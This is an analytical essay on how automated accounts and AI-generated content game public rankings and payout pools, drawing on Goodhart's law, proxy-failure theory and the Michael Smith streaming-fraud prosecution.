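# Leaderboard Gaming by Automated Accounts and What It Teaches About Proxy Metrics

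## What a public ranking measures and why pressure breaks it

A public ranking orders songs, apps, products, posts or people by a public metric, a number that anyone can see and many can influence. Examples include a song's play count, a hotel's star rating and a forum user's karma score (a running total of votes from other users). Platforms rank by these numbers because they cannot measure what they would like to rank by. A music service counts plays because nobody can count enjoyment. An app store counts installs in place of usefulness, and an AI benchmark, a shared test on which developers compare models, counts correct answers in place of ability. A quantity used in place of another in this way is a proxy. Gaming a proxy is raising it in ways that do not raise, or that lower, what it stands for.

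A person and a few friends can game a ranking by hand in an evening, but automated accounts do it by the thousand. A simple script or an AI agent runs these accounts. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, websites and accounts. The end state is capture, in which gamed entries hold the top places in a ranking or a large share of a payout.

Public rankings nearly always work through the same loop. Accounts send in signals, which are the units the metric counts, such as plays, installs, votes or reviews. The platform adds them up, and the total sets a rank or a payment. A high rank then brings in more signals, because people look at the top of a list first and often look no further. *Cheating in Ranking Systems* (Dery, Hermel and Jelnov, 2019), a game-theoretic study of app stores, collects some evidence for this last step. A website's rank affects how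 likely people are to click on it, beyond the effect of its relevance, and in one study users would pay at least $4.50 more for a top-ranked app than for the same app unranked.

The loop lets bought activity attract real activity. A developer who pays for the first thousand installs may get the next ten thousand from real people who saw the app on a chart. This also makes manipulation harder to prove, since most of the count can be genuine by the time anyone investigates. Where the metric determines a payment but not a chart position, manipulators use last month's payout to buy next month's fake plays.

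### What a gamer needs

Five things go into a gaming operation: accounts, content, signals, a rule that converts signals into reward, and a way to stay unnoticed.

Platforms count accounts when they mean to count people. Sybil accounts are multiple accounts that one party controls but the system counts as separate people. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows that a network with no central authority to vouch for identities cannot rule them out, except under assumptions about equal resources and coordination that no real network meets. A commercial platform is its own central authority, but if it checks only an email address or a phone number, it makes identities harder to obtain without tying them to people. That difficulty can still lead manipulators to reuse accounts, which leaves evidence. Rating an app on Google Play required a Google account, a registered phone and an installed copy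 of the app, and Dery and colleagues report that manipulators therefore reused their accounts, some of them rating up to 500 apps a day with five stars each.

The gamer also needs content for the signals to apply to, such as a song, an app, a product listing or a post. Synthetic content, which is mostly AI-generated, is not fraudulent in itself, but it has made content very cheap to produce. It also helps the gamer go unnoticed, because a million plays would look odd on one unknown song but not when spread across a hundred thousand songs at ten plays each. Michael Smith, the American musician whom prosecutors charged with streaming fraud in 2024, had a catalogue of AI-generated songs for this purpose.

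Without a conversion rule that turns the numbers into money, inflating them is only vandalism. The rule may assign a share of a royalty pool, award a chart position that brings sales, or set a threshold above which a channel earns advertising money. Platforms usually publish these rules because honest creators reasonably want to know how they will be paid, so a gamer can also work out the return before spending anything.

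Two different operations fit this description. In the first, automated accounts act as a fake audience, producing signals even though no person heard the song or used the app. A platform that identifies these false signals can delete them. In the second, a real audience is fed automated content. This case is harder because people do watch the mass-produced video, so there are no false views to delete, and the complaint has to be about what the metric stands for. One operator can run both.

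### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Economists met this problem long before music services did. To control inflation, central banks in the early 1970s began setting policy by measures of the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships with income had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". His paper from that period, reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), is about Britain's unhappy experience with the monetary policy it had adopted in 1971.

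In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a first-person account posted on a central-banking blog, Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. One detail in the account is stronger evidence than this description suggests. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 had disturbed monetary relationships of every kind, yet the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. The same shocks hit the measures they had not chosen, which makes those measures a rough control group. The comparison is imperfect because a measure chosen for its steady record probably owes some of that steadiness to chance, and would tend to become less steady even without pressure.

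The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in her 1997 article *'Improving ratings'* on audit in British universities. *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, quotes it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is easier to remember than Goodhart's sentence, but it makes a stronger claim because it omits his "tend to". The hedge is worth keeping, since some rankings have stayed useful under a good deal of pressure.

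Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, had his own version of Goodhart's law, which arguably came first. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote it in full in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Campbell said that the more people rely on a social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to falsify it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the activity it was set up to track. Goodhart's sentence covers only the damage to the indicator, not the damage to the activity. On a music service, the indicator is damaged when play counts are faked, and the activity is damaged when a songwriter moves the chorus to the front because a skipped song does not count as a play.

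One of Campbell's examples was Chicago, where people distrusted the vote totals despite elaborate safeguards but trusted the census, which had hardly any. Votes determined who got jobs and money, while very little depended on the census at that time.

Pressure can break a ranking even when nobody is dishonest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, study workers who divide their effort among several tasks when the employer can measure some tasks better than others. Paying more for the measured task draws effort away from the others. A fixed wage can therefore be the right contract even when good, objective measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentives, partly because a strong response takes more effort away from the other tasks. An app developer with forty hours a week, for example, might split them between fixing crashes and designing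 prompts that catch users in a good mood and ask for a rating. If the chart depends on ratings, the developer will move hours to the prompts. The app will still crash even though every rating is honest and the store measures ratings without error, so counting them more accurately would not help.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

"Goodhart's law" now covers several different failures, and a remedy for one may not work against another. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four. In their model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a metric, and accepts whatever scores above some cut-off. A platform that runs a top-100 chart is this kind of regulator.

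Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law and the only one that nobody can avoid. If the metric equals the goal plus some noise, the entries with the highest scores tend to have both high quality and good luck, so their quality is predictably lower than their scores. The number one song of the week is probably good, but it probably also came out in a quiet week or was used in a popular video. No one has cheated, and picking the top song is still the best bet available, but the song is probably not as good as its count suggests.

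In extremal Goodhart, selecting for high values of a proxy reaches a range where its usual relationship to the goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change is sharp. Up to a point, the more a listener plays a recording, the more they like it. But a three-minute recording of rain left on repeat for eight hours gets 160 plays in a night, even though the listener sleeps through nearly all of them. A service that learned how plays relate to liking from ordinary evening listening will rank the rain above almost any song.

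Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds so many in one place that they change the wind. A music service's home page can affect play counts in the same way, which is the platform's side of the loop described earlier. Once the service gives its most-played songs the best slots, plays partly reflect that placement instead of only what people went looking for. This can happen even when the service knows about it.

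In adversarial Goodhart, someone else manipulates the metric for their own ends. For example, a seller who knows that a shop sorts by star rating buys five hundred five-star reviews to move their product up the list. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this from cobra effects, in which the regulator's incentive itself creates the bad behaviour. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where people began to breed cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. A song made only for software to play is an example of a cobra effect, because it would not exist without the payout.

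*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to the blog post in which Garrabrant first set out the four kinds, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional kind does not feel like what the original law was about. The second objection is a strong one, because Goodhart was describing relationships that broke down after someone put pressure on them, whereas noise is there from the start. The first is also fair, especially here, since nearly every case of automated gaming is adversarial and the label doesn't help tell them apart. But Manheim and Garrabrant also observe that an adversary works through the other mechanisms, by making the noise worse, pushing the metric into unfamiliar territory or setting it directly, and cases of gaming do differ in which of these they use. A bot that plays a song all night sets the metric directly, while a publisher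 who floods a service with rain recordings for real sleepers pushes it into territory where plays no longer indicate enjoyment.

### A worked example

In the basic regressional model, each of 1,000 entrants on a chart has a true quality Q and some luck E, both drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The chart shows only the proxy P = Q + E. Across all entrants, the correlation between P and Q is 0.71.

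Look first at the honest top 1%, which is ten entrants.

1. The variance of P is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
2. The top 1% of a standard normal lies above 2.33 and has a mean of 2.67. Multiplying by 1.41 gives a cut-off of about 3.3 and a mean P of about 3.8.
3. Q and E contribute equally to P, so on average half of any score is quality. Mean Q in the top ten is therefore about 1.9.

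The chart identifies good entrants. It overstates the quality of its top ten by a factor of two, but an entrant with a Q of 1.9 is still better than about 97% of the field. The order within the top ten is much less informative, because the correlation between P and Q among the top 1% is only about 0.3.

Now let 20 of the 1,000 be poor entrants with Q = −1 who buy enough signals to add 5 to their proxy.

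1. Each of them scores P = −1 + E + 5 = 4 + E. Their average score is 4, a little above the honest top ten's average.
2. The new cut-off t for the top ten is the value at which the expected number of honest entrants above t, plus the expected number of gamers above t, makes ten. It comes out at about 4.2.
3. About 42% of the gamers clear it, which is 8.5 of the 20. Among the 980 honest entrants about 0.15% clear it, or 1.5.
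4. Those 1.5 honest survivors have a mean P of 4.6 and so a mean Q of 2.3. Mean quality in the top ten is (8.5 × −1 + 1.5 × 2.3) / 10, or about −0.5.

So 2% of the entrants take eight or nine of the top ten places, and the mean quality of the top ten is now lower than that of ten entrants picked at random, which would be close to zero. But the correlation between P and Q over all 1,000 entrants has fallen only from 0.71 to about 0.60. An analyst who checked the metric across the whole catalogue would find it somewhat noisier than before and might well leave it alone.

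The size of the boost matters a great deal:

| Amount added to the proxy | Gamed entries in the top ten | Mean quality of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 9.8 | −0.9 |

A half-hearted campaign barely shows, and one twice the size takes the chart.

Much of the damage depends on the assumption that the gamers are of low quality. If the same 20 entrants had been good ones, with Q = 1, they would have needed to add only 3 to reach the same scores. They would have taken the same places, and mean quality would have fallen from 1.9 to about 1.2. In the model of Dery and colleagues, the probability of cheating rises with an app's honest rating when apps cheat some of the time and the rate of false alarms is the same for all. Those with the worst products might instead cheat most, because they have the least to hope for from honest competition.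 Both patterns could be true in different markets, and a platform that wants to know how much gaming harms its chart has to find out which one it has.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) develops the general theory for this set-up, in which the measure equals the goal plus a discrepancy. It calls the law weak when pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it does harm. Which one applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal fades among the top scorers, but extremely slowly. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation among top scorers turns negative.

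El-Mhamdi and Hoang also derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when tails are heavy. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, selecting more strictly than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. No play count tracks enjoyment that closely, and a top-100 chart drawn from millions of songs selects far more strictly than 1%. Honest charts still work because their errors are mostly mild, but gaming adds large errors. In the worst case they consider, the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, as happened on a small scale with the 20 poor entrants, and further selection can do unlimited harm.

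### When gaming pays

Whether anyone bothers to add 5 to a proxy is a question of money. Write v for the reward that one counted signal brings, p for the chance that the platform counts it, and c for the cost of producing it. Gaming pays when

p × v > c.

Gaming a ranking can be profitable despite a high detection rate if fake signals are cheap enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a play earns 0.4 cents and a fake play costs 0.04 cents. The gamer breaks even if one fake play in ten counts. If the platform catches 85% of fake plays, the gamer still expects 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06 cents from each, a 50% return on costs.

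If the gamer also loses an amount L for each caught signal, through a ban or the return of past earnings, the condition becomes p × v > c + (1 − p) × L. In the example, a loss of 0.03 cents per caught play is enough to make the operation unprofitable. Sybil accounts are hard to penalize, however, because an account opened last week has no reputation or balance to lose. An established app has both, and in Dery and colleagues' model, a higher-rated app loses more from a ban.

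Where payment is proportional to the count, the rule applies to each signal separately. On a chart, as the table shows, the first few units of boost have almost no effect and the next ones carry an entry through most of the top ten, so a gamer has to compare the cost of the whole campaign with the value of the place, multiplied by the chance of getting and keeping it. Chart gaming therefore rewards those who can afford a large campaign, while a payment pool is also open to small operators.

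Once gaming is worthwhile, the amount to expect depends on how fast its cost rises. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who know the formula that will score them and can inflate their data at a cost. In the simplest case, the cost of the next unit of inflation is k times the inflation so far. If each unit raises the score by b, people stop when the cost of the next unit equals b, at an inflation of b/k. Doubling the weight that the formula puts on a quantity therefore doubles the manipulation of it, as does halving the cost.

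When inflating a score is equally hard for everyone in that model, everyone inflates by the same amount, and the statistician can subtract it. Nobody gains from the effort. A chart would not even need the subtraction, because adding 5 to the scores of all 1,000 entrants leaves their order unchanged. Gaming damages a ranking when it is unequal, because some entrants can inflate their scores more easily or have fewer scruples than others. Unfortunately for honest entrants, they can restore the order by cheating as well.

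The platform's interests are only partly opposed to the gamer's. Dery and colleagues analyse a game in which an app chooses whether to cheat, an imperfect detector may raise an alert, and the store decides whether to ban the app. The store takes a commission on the app's revenue, including revenue from cheating. If that commission is worth more to the store than the reputation it loses by letting a cheat stay, it never bans and the app always cheats. If the detector misses too many cheats, the app always cheats even though the store bans on every alert. Between these cases, the app cheats some of the time and the store bans some of the time, with cheating becoming more common as the commission rises.

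Less obviously, gaming also becomes more common as the detector wrongly flags more honest apps, because a developer who has a fair chance of being banned anyway has less reason to stay honest. An aggressive filter can therefore lower p for the gamer and still make gaming more attractive. The model treats the cost of fake reviews as negligible, so it is of little use for understanding c, which is central to much of the practical fight over identities.

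### What platforms' own figures leave out

Most public numbers about gaming come from the platforms, which report how many fake reviews they blocked, accounts they removed or plays they declined to pay for. These counts leave out any gaming the platforms missed, so they can't measure the full size of the problem.

Suppose a company reports that it removed 100 million fake signals in a year, all of them truly fake. If its detectors find 95% of fakes, about 5 million got through. If they find 20%, 400 million did. The reported count is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from it how many fakes remain. Changes from one year to the next are just as hard to interpret. A rise can mean more gaming, better detection or a lower threshold for calling something fake, and a fall can mean that gamers have learned to avoid the detector.

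The platform may not know its detection rate either. Dery and colleagues assume that both sides know the detector's error rates, reasoning that the platform tests the detector on cases where the answer is known. Such a test measures performance against past fakes. The test set and the removals both lack any newer methods that the platform has not yet recognized.

Goodhart noted in his account of monetary targets that authorities who have set a target often want to show they have met it, and may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation to claim success. A platform that sells advertising based on its user numbers, or takes a commission on sales, similarly has reasons to publish a large figure for fakes removed and a small one for fakes remaining. Better evidence of how many fakes remain comes from people who found them without the platform's detector: investigators with bank records,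 researchers who bought the fake signals themselves, or people who gamed the rankings and whose accounts of the business came out in court.

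## Royalty pools and fake listeners

Court papers on fake music streaming are detailed largely because Michael Smith wrote so much down. Prosecutors quote emails in which he described what he expected a fake play to earn, which checks worried him and how he responded to them. Gaming a streaming service takes fewer steps than gaming a chart. Smith's songs never had to reach a top 100 or be found by real listeners, because each counted play earned a little money by itself.

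### How a royalty pool pays

Streaming services do not set a price for a play. Prosecutors describe the usual arrangement in the indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). A service hands over a percentage of its revenue for each period, and the people who made the music share that sum in proportion to plays. This is a pro-rata pool, and the rule fits on one line:

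payment for a track = pool × (plays of that track ÷ plays of all tracks)

An American service typically pays into separate pools for the rights to a song's recording and its composition. Performers and record companies share the money for recordings, which reaches them through distributors, the firms that deliver music to the services. Songwriters and publishers share the money for compositions, which goes through collecting bodies such as the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that the US Copyright Office designated for the purpose. The distributors and collecting bodies all divide the money using the services' play data, so someone who owns both the recording and the composition gets paid from both pools for the same fake play.

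In an invented example, a month's pool is $1 million and real listeners play 250 million songs. Each play earns 0.4 cents, so an artist with a million plays receives $4,000. A gamer then adds a million fake plays. The pool is still $1 million, but 251 million plays now share it. The gamer collects $3,984 and the artist's payment drops by $16. An artist with 10,000 plays loses 16 cents out of $40.

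In general, if there are N honest plays and f fake ones, the gamer takes a fraction f/(N + f) of the pool, all of it from honest artists, who each lose that same fraction of their income. The service is best placed to spot the fake plays, but it pays out $1 million with or without them, so it has less reason to act than the artists do. It still has a reputation to protect, and record companies can complain.

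A pro-rata pool is also weak because a subscriber pays a flat fee but can play any number of songs. An account that plays 640 songs a day has sixteen times as much influence over the pool as someone who listens to 40, though both pay the same. A user-centric payout divides each subscriber's fee only among the creators that subscriber played, so an account could never earn its owner more than it had paid in.

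### Smith's arithmetic

Smith, a musician from North Carolina, began using automated accounts in 2017 to play music he already had. He bought email addresses in bulk, registered accounts under invented names and usually chose family plans, which cost less per person. According to the indictment, he had as many as 10,000 active accounts at times. His methods were mostly simple. He paid people in the United States and abroad to type in the registrations, and the fake listeners were small scripts playing songs in browser tabs on rented cloud computers.

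On October 20, 2017 he emailed himself an estimate of what the operation could earn:

1. 52 cloud accounts with 20 bot accounts each made 1,040 bot accounts.
2. Each could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 plays.
3. At an average royalty of half a cent, those plays would earn $3,307.20 a day.
4. That came to $99,216 a month and $1,207,128 a year.

An account that plays 636 songs a day starts a new one about every two and a quarter minutes, day and night, which no human subscriber does.

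His estimate leaves out costs, but a rough calculation shows how large his margin was. If a family plan for six costs $15 a month, each account costs $2.50. At Smith's rate, an account makes about 19,000 plays a month, worth $95. In the earlier condition for when gaming pays, c is 0.013 cents and v is half a cent, so the accounts pay for themselves if the services count one play in 38. A filter that caught 90% of the plays would still have left him a good profit on the subscriptions.

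The real margins were thinner. Prosecutors say that between about 2020 and 2023 Smith moved $1.3 million of royalties onto the debit cards that paid for the accounts. He also had to pay for computing and labour, and give partners a share. The estimate of half a cent a play was also too high. In February 2024 he boasted in an email that his music had generated over 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019, which is about 0.3 cents a play. He made up for the lower rate with volume, averaging more than 2 million plays a day over those five years, over three times what he had planned for in 2017.

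### Why he needed so many songs

This kind of fraud used to be fairly easy to spot. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes the older method as uploading a few tracks and having bots play them repeatedly. A service could notice it just by looking at the play counts of individual songs.

Smith's planned 661,440 plays a day come to about 241 million a year. How suspicious that looks depends on the size of the catalogue:

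| Songs in the catalogue | Plays per song per day | Plays per song per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,614 | 2.4 million |
| 10,000 | 66 | 24,000 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 2,400 |

The royalties are the same in every row. If Smith had used only 100 songs, each would have had as many streams as a hit, even though nobody had heard of it. Spreading the same streams over 100,000 songs would have left each with too few to attract much attention.

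His emails show that he understood this. On October 4, 2018, he told two associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams" to avoid raising issues with "the powers that be". That December he wrote that they needed songs fast to get around the anti-fraud policies that "these guys are all using now". In May 2019 he described a limit he kept hitting: "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down."

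Before turning to AI, Smith used a music publicist's catalogue and offered other musicians fake plays for a fee or a share of their royalties, but neither gave him nearly enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company and a music promoter, both unnamed in the indictment. Under a February 2019 contract, the company was to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month and give Smith full ownership of them. In return, it would receive $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was greater, so it could earn more when the bots played the songs more.

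The songs arrived as files with random strings of letters and numbers for names. Smith generated titles and artists for them. The prosecutors reproduce part of the catalogue, which includes the songs "Zygotic Washstands" and "Zyme Bedewing" and the artists Calm Baseball and Camel Edible. The chief executive told Smith in March 2019 that they were making "not 'music,'" but "instant music". By August 2020 the executive was reporting that the quality was 10 to 20 times better and that the software could produce vocals. Nobody was listening, but better songs were less likely to make a reviewer suspicious if one did play them.

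The payout rule gives people a reason to make songs for software to play. Smith needed hundreds of thousands of them because services checked individual songs. Without those checks, a hundred would have earned as much. The checks raised his costs, and for a while a shortage of music held him back. Once AI made songs cheap to produce, the checks mainly determined how he spread his plays. Services that pay nothing for a track below a minimum number of plays make such spreading harder, though the threshold also affects honest musicians with small audiences.

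Prosecutors slightly misstate how thinly the plays were spread. They say in the indictment that with a billion plays over tens of thousands of songs, each song would get only "a couple" of plays. Divided among 50,000 songs, a billion plays is 20,000 each. A song with 20,000 plays over several years is unremarkable on a large service, so their argument still holds, but these songs had as many plays as modestly successful music.

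Spreading the plays did not hide the total from anyone who added them up by owner. WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026) puts the number of bot plays in a single month of 2023 at 80.9 million, which is what about 4,200 accounts would produce if they played nonstop at Smith's rate of 636 songs a day. According to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), the month was April and the plays all came from family plans on YouTube Music, where Taylor Swift's entire catalogue had 9.3 million. The comparison exaggerates how large Smith was on the service as a whole, because he favoured family plans and Swift's fans also listen in other ways. But it is a very good guide to where to look, because an owner with hundreds of thousands of obscure songs had almost nine times as many plays as one of the world's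 most popular musicians on the kind of subscription that is cheapest to buy in bulk.

### Warnings and denials

The services and distributors noticed Smith early. On March 6, 2018, one distributor told him that one of his songs fit the pattern of streaming abuse. He asked the distributor to release it anyway and said he had no intention of committing fraud. Around October, the same distributor told him that several services had reported abuse and that it planned to remove all his releases. "There is absolutely no fraud going on whatsoever!" he replied, and asked how to appeal.

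In March 2019 a streaming service told another distributor that it believed Smith had faked plays on two albums. His reply shows that this time there were consequences. He complained about withheld money, demanded the return of his music, and asked for proof. He also said he had worked with promotion companies "who claim to be legitimate".

That was a lie, but it was plausible because a musician can hire a promoter in good faith and find out later that the promoter bought bot plays. A service that sees only the plays cannot easily tell this musician from Smith. Explaining the evidence to accused customers would also show the guilty ones how to avoid being caught. So Smith could demand proof as indignantly as an innocent person would, knowing that his accusers had reasons not to give it.

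By June 5, 2019, less than three months after that accusation, Smith was telling his partners that they had reached 88 million plays and were earning about $110,000 a month, a little more than he had forecast in 2017. The two partners were each receiving 10%. In the same message, he asked for another 10,000 songs so that he could "spread this out more".

Novaknown concludes that the warning did not stop Smith but "told him how to avoid the next one". This is plausible for the March 2018 warning, which concerned one song and came months before he began asking for large numbers of songs. It is less clear for the October notice, because he wrote the email about "a TON of content" in the first days of that month, possibly before the notice arrived. He seems to have learned more from seeing which songs disappeared than from any one letter.

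Removal by one distributor also did little to keep Smith off the services, because another could take him on as a new customer, whatever the first knew. One distributor had threatened to remove his releases, but by the time of the 2019 accusation he was dealing with a different one. In March 2023 he promised yet another distributor that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming.

In March and April 2023, the MLC stopped his royalties and confronted him. His representatives answered that he was the human author of all his works, explained how he composed so quickly, and attributed the plays to promoters who also worked for the major record labels. This cut off one stream of songwriting money five years after the first warning. The MLC could not stop his payments for recordings because it does not handle them.

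### The plea and the missing millions

Smith pleaded guilty on March 19, 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The indictment had also charged him with wire fraud and conspiracy to launder money. He told the judge, "I knew that it was illegal to lie to get money," according to CMU, a music-business news service. The count he admitted carried a maximum of five years in prison, and he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Stereogum.

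The $8.09 million forfeiture is well short of the "more than $10 million" in the indictment and the $12 million Smith boasted of, but the three figures measure different things. The indictment gives the amount a grand jury alleged the whole scheme had obtained, before any trial had tested the number. The forfeiture is a sum both sides accepted in a plea agreement covering one of the three counts. The $12 million was a sales figure from Smith, who habitually lied about his music. His partners' shares may account for some of the difference. If two people each took 10%, Smith would have kept about $8 million out of $10 million, which is close to the forfeited amount, but this is only an inference from the numbers. The forfeiture is the safest figure for what the fraud earned, and it is more likely to be too low than too high.

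On October 6, 2026, Judge John Koeltl of the federal court in Manhattan sentenced Smith to 18 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Complex had reported an expected term of 46 to 57 months. The department called the case its first criminal charge over streaming fraud assisted by "super intelligence", its term for the software behind Zygotic Washstands. *AI로 음악 만들고 재생은 봇으로...100억대 스트리밍 사기 美 남성 징역형* (정, 2026) reports that two years of supervision follow the prison term.

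### Did any artist lose much?

Smith's lawyers wanted him to avoid prison. In a letter that Novaknown quotes, they called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and argued that the fraud had not cost any one musician or songwriter significant money. They added that artificial streaming went on throughout the business, including at major labels, and that the court should not punish one man for it. Koeltl replied that "the victims are the artists."

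The defence was probably right about the size of each loss. In the invented example above, a gamer makes almost $4,000 while an artist earning $40 a month loses 16 cents, and a real pool divides the loss among far more people. But the formula rules out the conclusion that nobody lost money, because the other claimants on a pool together lost exactly what Smith took from it. Cooke (2026) explains in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* that services share out their revenue each month, so money that goes to a scammer leaves less for everyone else.

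Smith's fake subscribers paid fees, and a percentage of those fees went into the pools, so the net loss to artists was somewhat less than his takings. It can't have been much less, because even the lowest estimate of his takings is about six times the $1.3 million he put on the cards, and the services kept part of that money.

The tiny individual losses also help explain how the scheme lasted seven years. No musician would notice 16 cents missing or hire a lawyer to recover it. Complaints had to come from organisations that could see the whole pool. Several did complain, but each could withhold only the money it handled.

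The argument at sentencing was partly about how to deter others. According to Cooke, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, an industry group, told the court that people saw little legal risk in manipulating streams, while the defence thought the "enormous media attention" was deterrent enough. The owner of a banned bot account can replace it with a new email address and a few dollars. A prosecution reaches the person behind all the accounts and can take back years of earnings at once. But this was the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States, after an earlier case in Denmark, and it came eight years after the first warning, so someone considering the same fraud today would still think prison very unlikely.

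### Synthetic songs on Deezer

Smith's 2019 contract gave him at most 10,000 songs a month. In July 2026, the French streaming service Deezer was receiving that many AI-generated tracks in less than three hours. Deezer scans new uploads for synthetic music and publishes the results. AI-generated tracks rose from about 10% of its daily uploads in January 2025 to over half, about 90,000 a day, by July 2026.

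Synthetic tracks make up more than half of the new music arriving on Deezer each day but draw only 1% to 3% of plays. The company judged up to 85% of those plays fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. If 15% of the plays of synthetic tracks are real, those real plays account for less than half a percent of all plays on the service.

It would be easy to read these numbers as proof that streaming fraud is now mostly an AI problem. Multiplying them out gives a different picture:

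| If synthetic tracks draw | Fraudulent plays of synthetic tracks, as a share of all plays | Their share of all fraudulent plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of plays | 0.85% | 11% |
| 3% of plays | 2.55% | 32% |

Even at the top of the range, about two-thirds of the fraudulent plays on Deezer go to music that the company does not class as synthetic. A play of a synthetic track is at least ten times as likely to be fake as a play of anything else, so the label is useful for deciding where to look for fraud. But a service that banned synthetic music would still have most of its fake plays, and the people behind the rest could switch to other recordings, just as Smith switched from other recordings to synthetic ones.

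The calculation is rough. It applies fraud rates from 2025 to a share of plays that may have been lower that year, in which case synthetic tracks accounted for even less of the fraud. The "up to 85%" figure is also a peak. Deezer uses its own detectors to identify both synthetic tracks and fraudulent plays, so detection errors affect every figure. If Deezer flags plays of synthetic tracks on weaker evidence than plays of other music, that bias accounts for part of the gap between 85% and 8%.

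The upload figures are a poor guide to harm, because a song that nobody plays takes nothing from a pro-rata pool. Most of the 90,000 may be unplayed songs by hobbyists or people hoping for a hit. But the figures do show that the shortage of songs that held Smith back in 2018 has ended. Someone who wants a hundred thousand songs to game the pool today no longer needs a contract with a chief executive, and checks on individual songs now do much less to raise the cost of the scheme.

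### Distributors and Congress

Paid accounts and access to the services are harder to get than songs. Distributors control that access, and Smith's dealings with at least three of them show that one distributor's suspicion does little good if the next will accept a signed promise. In September 2026 the IFPI, the international trade body for record companies, reached an agreement with distributors. Cooke notes that distributors and services are already introducing technical checks and "know your customer" procedures, which establish who is uploading the music. Smith used invented names for his listeners but received the complaints under his own name. Such procedures would have mattered a good deal in his case if the distributors had also told each other about customers they had caught.

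Distributors have mixed incentives, though. A distributor that takes a commission on royalties earns more from a customer with billions of plays, just as an app store that takes a percentage of sales earns more from a developer who cheats. Strict distributors also lose business to lax ones, which is a reason to set common rules for all distributors and to doubt rules that some can opt out of.

In response to a congressional request, the US Copyright Office opened an inquiry into streaming fraud on October 7, 2026, the day after Smith's sentencing. The office lists bot farms, click farms, playlist stuffing and the hijacking of real people's accounts among the methods in use on its page *Music Streaming Fraud*, and says that efforts to prevent them have had "varying degrees of success". Hijacking would defeat some of the checks that might have caught Smith, because a stolen account has a real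 owner with a real payment card and a history of ordinary listening.

The office is asking how common the fraud is, what contributes to it, how well existing methods work, and whether the remedy should be voluntary or written into law. Nobody outside the companies can currently say how common the fraud is, because the services hold the play data and each publishes what it chooses. Initial comments were due on November 23, 2026, and replies are due on December 21.

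## Creator payments and mass-produced content for real audiences

Michael Smith faked his listeners because people weren't going to choose to play Calm Baseball. Others automate only the content: they generate thousands of pictures, videos or books, real people look at some of them, and a platform pays for the attention. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X pay creators by some measure of views or engagement, through bonuses or a share of advertising money, and Amazon's Kindle Unlimited pays for e-books in a similar way.

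### Searching by volume

The method has five steps:

1. Generate many variants of a picture, video or text with an AI model.
2. Post them across many accounts.
3. Read the view counts after a few hours or days.
4. Make more of whatever did well and drop the rest.
5. Collect the bonus or the advertising money and start again.

People in Pakistan, India, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia were making a living this way on Facebook by 2024, according to Gizmodo. They posted dozens of images a day, sometimes hourly, on as many accounts as they could run, because Facebook might invite accounts that posted consistently to join its bonus programme.

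This is a search for what the ranking algorithm favours. Outsiders can't see the formula that orders a feed, but anyone can post something and count the views, so each post is an easy test. One hit may be luck, as part of any number one song's success is. By posting fifty variants of the hit, the operator can find out whether the theme works without needing to know why.

*AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms*, an article on the technology site 404 Media, compares mass-posting synthetic content to guessing a PIN by trying every combination. ("AI slop" is the common name for low-quality synthetic content.) It cites one short video, of a creature turning into a spider and then a giraffe in a shopping mall, that had 362 million views. A feed mostly promotes what it predicts people will respond to, so an operator who tests what the algorithm promotes is also testing human reactions.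 The article therefore overstates its case when it argues that the intended audience is the algorithm and not people. The PIN comparison also leaves out that a person who clicks on one synthetic image tends to get more of them, whereas a lock doesn't change after a guess.

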